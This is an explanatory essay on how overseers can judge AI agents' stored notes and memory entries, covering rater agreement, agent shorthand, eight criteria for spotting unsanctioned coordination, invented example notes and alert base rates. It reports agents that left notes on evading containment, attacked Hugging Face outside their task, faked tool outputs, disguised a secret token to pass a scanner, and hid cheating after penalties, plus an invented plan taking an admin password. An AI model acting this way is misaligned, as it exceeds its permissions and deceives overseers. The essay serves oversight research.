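In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), two people read 120 single turns by agents and judged whether the agent had broken a particular rule or had treated a planted falsehood as true. They agreed on 87.5% of the turns, with a kappa of 0.74, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 52% of the turns by chance, since (0.875 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) is about 0.74.

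Two other studies compared people with models. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had raters label deceptive moves, such as false alibis, in logs of a game in which some agents play impostors. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) had one person and the model GPT-OSS-120B label what agents were doing in 56 steps from eight transcripts.

| What the raters looked for | Raters | Kappa | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
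| A broken rule or an accepted falsehood | Two people | 0.74 | *AgentCollabBench* |
| Deceptive moves in a game | Two people | 0.79 | *Lies We Can See* |
| Deceptive moves in a game | A person and a model | 0.71 | *Lies We Can See* |
| Retrieval | A person and a model | 0.43 | *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* |
| Planning | A person and a model | 0.22 | *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* |
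| Reasoning | A person and a model | 0.14 | *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* |

The low figure for planning matters because an overseer often has to decide whether a note is a plan. The model labelled 22 steps as planning and the person labelled 11. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that they agreed on only seven, so the person disagreed with about two-thirds of the model's planning labels. With one person and 56 steps, the study can't show which was right, but it suggests that the "planning" label is hard to apply consistently without a more exact definition.

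Agreement about deception was much higher, perhaps because the game had assigned some agents to be impostors. The raters didn't have to work out whether those agents had a reason to deceive, as an overseer reading an unexplained note usually must.

Kappa doesn't show whether a rater is too lenient or too harsh. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automatic evaluators with people on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An AI judge passed 39.9% of the episodes that people thought the agent had failed, but failed only 1.8% of those they thought it had completed successfully. A pass from a judge like this is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Its failing verdicts are more reliable, but when real misbehaviour is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false cases than true ones.

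The people in that study agreed least about whether an agent had followed policy, a question close to whether a note was sanctioned. None of the four evaluators did better on it than a rule that labeled every episode compliant.

Long records are harder to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three AI judges' verdicts on 200 samples of coding agents' work with the majority verdict of three human labellers on each sample. The AI judges agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had kept its environment intact. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track every action through a long log and work out the combined result.

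Showing raters less text can make their task easier but their verdicts less accurate. *AgentCollabBench* hid earlier turns so that its raters would judge only the current one. That suits a narrow question, but a memory entry may depend on something much earlier. In Liu and Zhao's audit, most of the memories that seemed unsupported by the passages they cited had support elsewhere in the conversation. Raters who saw only the cited passages might have agreed with each other and still been wrong.

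### Wording that outsiders can't follow

Some notes are hard to judge because the reader can't tell what they mean. The message-board founder's request for help ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". An outsider might recognise it as a request but not know what the problem was. Only the founder's reasoning makes clear that "no consumer" referred to the flaw's output being discarded.

Even with context, the investigators never worked out what another agent meant by "BIND_FORGE". OpenAI let them publish only 30 passages of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others and put angle brackets around the parts they were unsure about. They left one line of reasoning out of their report because they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

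Agents that spend a long time together can develop shorthand that puzzles people. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe a simulation that the AI company Emergence built to study groups of agents over weeks. In a later run, 80 agents spent 16 days in eight simulated worlds and came up with phrases nobody had taught them. SmarterArticles, drawing on a report in the Guardian, gives the share of messages that human reviewers couldn't follow in the first days:

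| Agents' model | Messages reviewers couldn't follow |
|---|---|
| Gemini | About 55% |
| OpenAI's model | About 50% |
| Claude | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek | About 20% |

Writing by agents using Qwen and Mistral models remained mostly readable. Some coverage again described the shorthand as a secret language, including Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026).

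SmarterArticles argues that the agents were compressing English, not writing in code. For example, one Claude agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands", meaning that the paper had passed three independent reviews. Agents in the simulation used "cold read" for a check by someone with no stake in the outcome. They used "clean null" when an agent had looked for a signal and confirmed there wasn't one, not when it simply had no data.

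A few translated examples don't show how many of the unreadable messages a glossary would explain. Emergence hadn't released the full transcripts by September, so outsiders couldn't check this. A plausible translation can also be wrong. Researchers could test a glossary by seeing whether people who have it can predict what recipients do after receiving messages that weren't used to write it.

An overseer who can't follow a note will probably ask a model to explain it. Another copy of the model that wrote the note may explain it best, because it is likely to use the same abbreviations, but it may also be the most inclined to share the writer's point of view. It would be safer to have that copy explain the words and let a person or a different model judge what the agent was doing.

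## Criteria for reading a note, with worked examples

Any one person's or model's reading of a note is unreliable, but many facts about a note don't depend on anyone's impression of it. The table lists eight questions an overseer can ask. They combine the experiments, the incident reports and the findings on people, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Question | Favours bookkeeping or planning | Favours coordination | Where to look |
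|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who could read the note? | Only later sessions of the same run | Agents on other runs | Access settings |
| 2. For whom is it worded? | Someone resuming this work | A named agent, or anyone who can reply | The text, next to ordinary notes on the same task |
| 3. What could a reader do with it? | Little, without this run's context | Something useful elsewhere | A trial with an outside reader |
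| 4. Which task does it serve? | The writer's own | Another agent's | The agents' assignments |
| 5. Was it requested or permitted? | Someone asked for a log or plan | Someone asked for a message, or the agent used a forbidden channel | Prompts, project files, rules |
| 6. Was it read, and did it change anything? | Only the writer's run used it | Another agent used it and acted differently | Read logs, reruns |
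| 7. What did the writer's reasoning say at the time? | It expected to lose its context | It named another reader | Chain of thought just before the write |
| 8. Does it match the record of actions? | It reports what the run did | It contains a falsehood that would steer another agent | Tool outputs, version history |

Some of these questions overlap with published guidance. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* covers most of questions 1, 4, 6 and 7. The news site The Decoder summarises METR's proposals for investigating incidents, which include asking how an agent's reasoning evolved and whether different instances colluded. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that an agent read another's note, that the note changed what the reader did, and that the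 writer intended that change.

### Readers, wording and usefulness

In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, four agents each got a short arithmetic task and a store for saving values. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one trial, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither agent was given the other's number. The prompts described the store as a way to avoid repeating work and never mentioned other agents.

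Both agents found the store empty and saved their sums, 34 and 39. Then they looked again, found each other's sums and submitted the product, 1,326. In later trials with GPT-6 Astra, both agents answered correctly in 49 of 50 trials, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher ran the trials on a separately built system. No pair succeeded when each agent had the same prompts but a private store. But the paired agents saved values in all 50 trials whether the store was shared or private, so their writing didn't depend on whether anyone else could read it.

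Knowing who could read a note lets us rule out some effects, but it doesn't show why the agent wrote it. If only the writer's run can open a note, the note can't influence another agent, however it is worded. An agent may still keep notes for its own use in a file that strangers can open.

A note's wording is the easiest evidence to collect and some of the weakest. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used prompts to give agents harmful or unwanted goals that they couldn't yet act on, then tested whether an ordinary agent in a later session would carry out the goal after reading the first agent's notes. It did in 71% of runs. When an AI auditor read the text of each note and blocked the ones it judged adversarial, the figure fell to 34%. The auditor did best on openly harmful notes and missed many that resembled an ordinary policy or lesson. It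 also looked for instructions to a future session, which good handover notes contain, so such an auditor would probably block many harmless notes too.

Comparing the notes with ordinary ones worked better. Das and colleagues had a model identify which notes carried the goal by comparing them with notes that an agent without the goal had written on the same task. The model's labels matched human labels on all 24 notes they checked. However, the model had the advantage of knowing which goal to look for, and a perfect score on 24 notes is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. An overseer can still use the method by giving an ordinary agent the same task and checking whether it writes similar notes.

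It is easier to test how a reader could use a note than what its writer intended. Occasionally this test rules out bookkeeping. In July 2026, some agents in the ExploitGym evaluation set up scripts to post information about the scorer to the message board after they had submitted their answers. Their own runs would be over by then, so the posts could not help those runs. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research paraphrase one agent as reasoning that this would help its peers, although it would never see the result itself. More often, a note is useful to others by accident. For example, a list of failed methods helps anyone with a similar task, which makes it a cue but not necessarily a signal.

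### Task, permission and effect

A reader can compare a note with its writer's assignment to see whose work the note advances. This is less helpful when two runs have the same task, because the note then serves both. The comparison can also mislead when an agent pursues its task indirectly. For example, an agent filling in a spreadsheet may store advice on getting into a package server because it needs files that it can't otherwise reach. The advice would seem unrelated to the spreadsheet, even though it serves the assigned task by forbidden means.

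Permission establishes whether a note was sanctioned, but gives only indirect evidence of what it was for. Most of the evidence for permission is in documents such as the system prompt. But an innocent request can have effects nobody asked for. The prompts in the arithmetic experiment included the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting". When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed those words, the number of trials in which at least one GPT-6 Astra agent read another's value fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The agents still looked at the store once, at the start, but never went back after their partner wrote something. An overseer who saw the agents exchanging results might suspect a secret arrangement when the main cause was a routine reminder to double-check.

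Logs of reads can also mislead. In one set of trials, GPT-5 Nano agents working in pairs often saved values in a shared store under short names such as "temp", and overwrote each other's values. The logs contain 76 reads of a value that another agent had written. In 61 of them, the reader was looking up a name it had used itself and got the value another agent had since saved there. No pair in those trials got the right answer.

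An agent may look up another agent's note on purpose and still ignore its contents. Deleting the note can show whether it affected what the reader did, but not whether the writer wanted it to.

### Reasoning and actions

If an agent's reasoning names a reader just before it writes a note, that is usually the best evidence of the note's purpose. However, an agent may mention others without having noticed any. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that had read another agent's value and found that 21 referred to another worker or agent. Twenty of the 21 did so before seeing any entry by another agent, so they were guessing from the task. The count also depends on the criteria used. A more lenient AI monitor labelled as many as 140 of the 381 as aware of someone else, partly because it counted remarks about checking for a value again.

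An agent's account of itself is weaker evidence than the reasoning it wrote down at the time. In *Fig* (2026), a system for drawing out behaviour in groups of agents, judges looking for sustained deception may not infer it from self-report alone. They record "unknown" when the evidence can't settle the matter, an option overseers also need.

Comparing a note with what the agent did catches false entries, though it may not show whether they are mistakes or lies. The record of actions can be false too. In about 7% of the July transcripts, METR and Redwood's investigators found tool calls whose results the agents had faked. One agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". Every case they found was a small and obvious test, but they might have missed more careful faking. Server logs outside the agent's reach are therefore better evidence than a transcript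 whose tool outputs the agent can alter.

### Four invented notes

The four notes in this part are invented, and so are the circumstances.

An agent is moving a shop's payment code to a new library. The user's project file tells it to keep a progress log, and it writes:

> Refunds and invoices done. The new library rounds yen wrongly, so DON'T use its currency module. Leave tax.py alone. Next session: start with subscriptions, then rerun all tests.

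The note is bookkeeping with a little planning, though its orders and capitals could alarm someone who had never seen a handover note. Only later sessions of this run can open the file, it serves the assigned task, the user asked for it, and the version history confirms the finished work. The overseer might still ask where "Leave tax.py alone" came from. If the user said it about one small change, the agent has recorded the instruction too broadly, as the agents studied by Liang and colleagues often did, and a later session may refuse to make a change that the user wants.

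A second agent has to fix the way a program reads dates. Its user approved an early plan but hasn't seen this revision:

> 1. Fix the date reader. 2. Run the tests. 3. The upload test needs admin rights, so take the admin password from the deployment settings. 4. Commit.

All of this is planning, and only step 3 is unsanctioned, since an assignment to fix dates doesn't include permission to use an admin password. A single label for the whole note would hide that, so the overseer should judge each step separately. Nothing suggests coordination, because the plan addresses no other agent and no other agent can read it. The overseer most urgently needs to know whether the agent has already taken the password, and can find out from the record of actions. The agent's reasoning may show whether it thought the upload test was part of the job or knew it was going too far.

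In the third case, an agent has almost used up its budget, and the operator asks it to brief the agent that will take over:

> The export drops the last row of files over 2 MB. I've ruled out the reader and the cache. Check the buffer next. Skip the slow tests. Add your result below.

In the fourth case, an overseer finds the same words in a package cache. Two runs could write to the cache, but the developer meant to keep them isolated because each run tested whether one agent could find the bug alone. Both notes could easily come from the same developer's runs, since OpenAI means most of its runs to be isolated but lets agents communicate in some.

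| Question | Handover that the operator requested | Same text in the package cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible readers | The second agent and the operator | Any run that uses the cache |
| 2. Wording | For someone taking over | For someone taking over |
| 3. Use to a reader | Saves repeating the search | Saves repeating the search |
| 4. Task served | The operator's one job | The writer's test and the other run's |
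| 5. Permission | Requested | Against the isolation rule |
| 6. Effect | The second agent checked the buffer | The other run checked the buffer |
| 7. Reasoning | "Brief the next agent" | Missing |
| 8. Match with actions | Accurate | Accurate |

A classifier given only the text has to give both notes the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them. To tell them apart, the overseer has to check the store, the assignments and the rules.

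The fourth note is certainly unsanctioned, but it may not be coordination. The writer might have saved it for itself in case its virtual computer reset, as some agents did on OpenAI's message board, and the other run might have found it by chance. If the missing reasoning were found and mentioned another agent with the same bug, the note would count as coordination. Otherwise, the overseer could check whether the writer ever reopened the note after a reset or checked below it for a result. If it did neither, the note's purpose is unknown. Whatever its purpose, the second run's score no longer measures what one agent can do alone.

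### What an alert is worth

A developer with many agents can't ask all eight questions about every note, so it will probably use a classifier to choose which notes to examine. Suppose that 1 note in 10,000 is unsanctioned coordination, and that the classifier catches 95% of these notes and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A million notes would include 100 cases of coordination, and the classifier would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the other 999,900 notes. Only about 0.9% of its alerts (95 of 10,094) would be correct.

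A second sign can help a lot. Suppose another feature appears in 40% of the coordination notes and 0.2% of the rest, so it is 200 times as common in coordination notes. Suppose also that it is independent of the classifier within each group, so that flagged and unflagged notes are equally likely to have it.

| | Alerts | Alerts with the second sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned coordination | 95 | 38 |
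| Other notes | 9,999 | 20 |
| Share that are right | 0.9% | 66% |

The shorter way to get this result is to multiply the odds by 200:

95/9,999 × 200 ≈ 1.9, and 1.9/(1 + 1.9) ≈ 66%

About a third of the alerts are still wrong. An overseer who acted only on alerts with both signs would also miss 57 of the 95 real cases the classifier caught.

In practice, signs are rarely independent, because they often have a common cause. If the classifier reacts to orders addressed to a reader, it will flag many ordinary handover notes. If the second sign is a request for a reply, which is also common in handover notes, it could appear in 10% of the false alarms instead of 0.2%. About 1,000 false alarms would then have both signs, along with the same 38 real cases, so under 4% of the alerts with both signs would be right.

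In the arithmetic experiment, agents saved values under matching names and looked up each other's values, and one agent mentioned "another worker". The task text named the two sums C_A and C_B, and its wording could be the common cause of all three observations, so they may not be separate signs of an arrangement.

Signs from different kinds of record, such as a note's text and a server's read log, are more likely to be independent. The reliability of an alert also depends on the store. If agents have already been exchanging messages there and 1 note in 10 is unsanctioned coordination, about 91% of the same classifier's alerts are correct.

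### Matching the response to the evidence

The right response to a note depends on how likely its worst reading is and how much damage there would be if that reading were true. If an alert has a 0.9% chance of being right, pausing the run is worthwhile only if it would prevent harm more than about 106 times as bad as the pause. Most pauses over a progress file wouldn't meet that standard, but a pause over agents that seem to be breaking into another company might.

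If a note is in its proper place, serves the assigned task and is authorized, the overseer can leave it alone. If one of these looks odd, as with the password step in the invented plan, the overseer can ask the agent, which takes little effort. The best questions are ones whose answers the overseer can check, such as which instruction prompted the note. An agent that has lost its context can only reconstruct its reasons from the same text the overseer is reading.

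When it matters whether a note is steering an agent, the overseer can rerun the agent without the note in an isolated copy of the environment. This takes many repetitions, so it suits a note that is guiding a long or important run.

An overseer can close a store without knowing what anyone meant by the notes in it. If runs that should be isolated can all write to the same cache, that is reason enough to close it. The overseer should copy the contents first, as OpenAI did on July 5 when it took the compromised Artifactory offline and preserved its storage. Once a store is closed, agents may just write their notes elsewhere. When Das and colleagues took away their agents' memory tool, the agents wrote the unwanted goal into ordinary files in 74% of sessions. Later agents carried out the goal in only 11% of runs, mainly because they first had to find the file.

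A full investigation makes sense when several kinds of record agree or when the possible harm is severe. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that investigating root causes could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

These steps don't always have to come in order. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they are paged about a severe alert and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also developing escalation rules, with unauthorised coordination between runs as one of the triggers. Requiring staff to prove an innocent explanation for every odd memory file would be unworkable, so the rule depends on reserving pages for alerts that are both serious and fairly reliable. The company says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached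 Hugging Face, but it made that judgement in hindsight, when it already knew the signs of the incident.

### Keeping notes that others can interpret

Developers could spare overseers much of this work by having agents state the context of each note when they write it. A short header would be enough:

> For: next session of this run. Purpose: resume after compaction. Requested by: project file. Based on: today's test output. Delete when: the change is merged.

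An agent could fill in the header carelessly or falsely, but its entries are specific enough for the overseer to check. If an agent says a note is for its own next session but never reopens it, while another run reads it repeatedly, the mismatch is worth a closer look. The "based on" line helps catch ordinary mistakes, because a later session can compare the claim with its source.

The software should record the author, the time and every reader, since agents can sign a note with any name. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own store where sharing isn't intended, and using separate sections of a store where it is. They argue against relying on agents to stay out of each other's notes. An agent's listing of the store included another agent's entry in 501 trials, and in 493 of these an agent went on to read another's value. These reads are easy to count if the log records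 authorship, as long as the count excludes agents that are only looking up their own names.

Expiry dates would help because old entries can stay influential for a long time. Das and colleagues ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the agent that wrote an unwanted goal and the one that might act on it. In eight of their tests, agents in these sessions added many notes, and in five of the eight the goal was still almost as effective at the end. In another, an agent in one of the sessions recognised the entry as malicious and added a warning, and later agents stopped acting on the entry. It is therefore useful to let agents attach corrections to a note while the software keeps the original, so an investigator can read both.

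### Notes as legal evidence

Lawyers may also want to read these notes. Rule 34 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the documents that each side in a lawsuit must hand over, and it covers data "stored in any medium". The law firm Steptoe concludes from this wording that agents' notes fall under the rule like any other record.

The notes could matter most in legal cases that depend on what someone knew. For example, a court can increase damages for wilful patent infringement, and a trade secret claim can depend on whether a company knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly. Lawyers usually have to infer such things from emails and drafts, but agents often write down what they know and why they are going ahead, as one agent did when it admitted that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task.

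Having to hand over a note doesn't make it admissible at trial or its contents true. If an agent writes "licence checked", that is poor evidence that it checked the licence. A court would also have to decide whether a company knows what its agent has stored in a file that no employee has opened. The eight questions could help in judging whether a note is true, but not in deciding what the company knows, which is a matter of law.

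The prospect of lawsuits could lead companies to keep more records or fewer. A company that expects a claim may have to stop its software from deleting scratch files, while one that worries about future claims may prefer its agents to write less, which would leave its own overseers with less to read.

### Whether intention is the right concept

Most of the eight questions still apply if language models have no intentions, because they concern access, permission and effects. One objection to this whole approach is that models may not have intentions, in which case there is no answer to what an agent meant by a note. Summerfield and colleagues make a related complaint about research on scheming. But a developer can separate two runs that share a cache without any theory of what the agents wanted.

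The remaining questions need a definition that doesn't depend on inner states. The biologists' idea of a signal can supply one when adapted for agents. Under this definition, a note is written for another agent if the writer would have written something different, or nothing, if its context had indicated that no other agent would read it. The private stores in the arithmetic experiment didn't test this, because the agents couldn't tell which kind of store they had. Abrahamsson and colleagues leave open whether agents ever write in order to be read.

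The distinction between confused and deliberate behavior is worth keeping because it affects which remedy will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused and only trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately undermining oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection. "Confused" and "deliberate" here stand for different predictions about what the model will do next, which a developer can check.

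### Whether penalties would only change the wording

The other, practical objection is that if developers penalise agents for suspicious notes, the agents may learn to write innocent-looking ones and carry on as before. The July agents adapted in this way without further training. METR and Redwood's investigators found that when a scanner rejected a file because it contained a secret token, one agent planned to disguise the token instead of leaving it out.

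Training could make this much worse. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a reasoning model when its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it. The experiment didn't test stored notes, but there is no obvious reason why they would be less affected.

The choice of what to penalise therefore matters. OpenAI plans to use reward models more widely in training to discourage misaligned behaviour. If such a model penalised writing to a forbidden store, an agent could avoid the penalty by staying out of the store or by hiding the write, though a server log might expose a hidden write. If it penalised phrases like "leave this for the other agents", the easiest way for an agent to avoid the penalty would be to drop the phrase. The agents could then keep sharing the same things, and overseers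 would lose much of the evidence for questions 2 and 7.

Suspicious wording is better used to choose which notes to investigate, with any penalties based on what the agents did. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer that retrains its models whenever it finds a bad note will tend to end up with models whose notes look good, whether or not their conduct has improved. The declared reader in a note's header has the same weakness, since an agent penalised for naming the wrong reader could learn to name the right one without changing the rest of the note.
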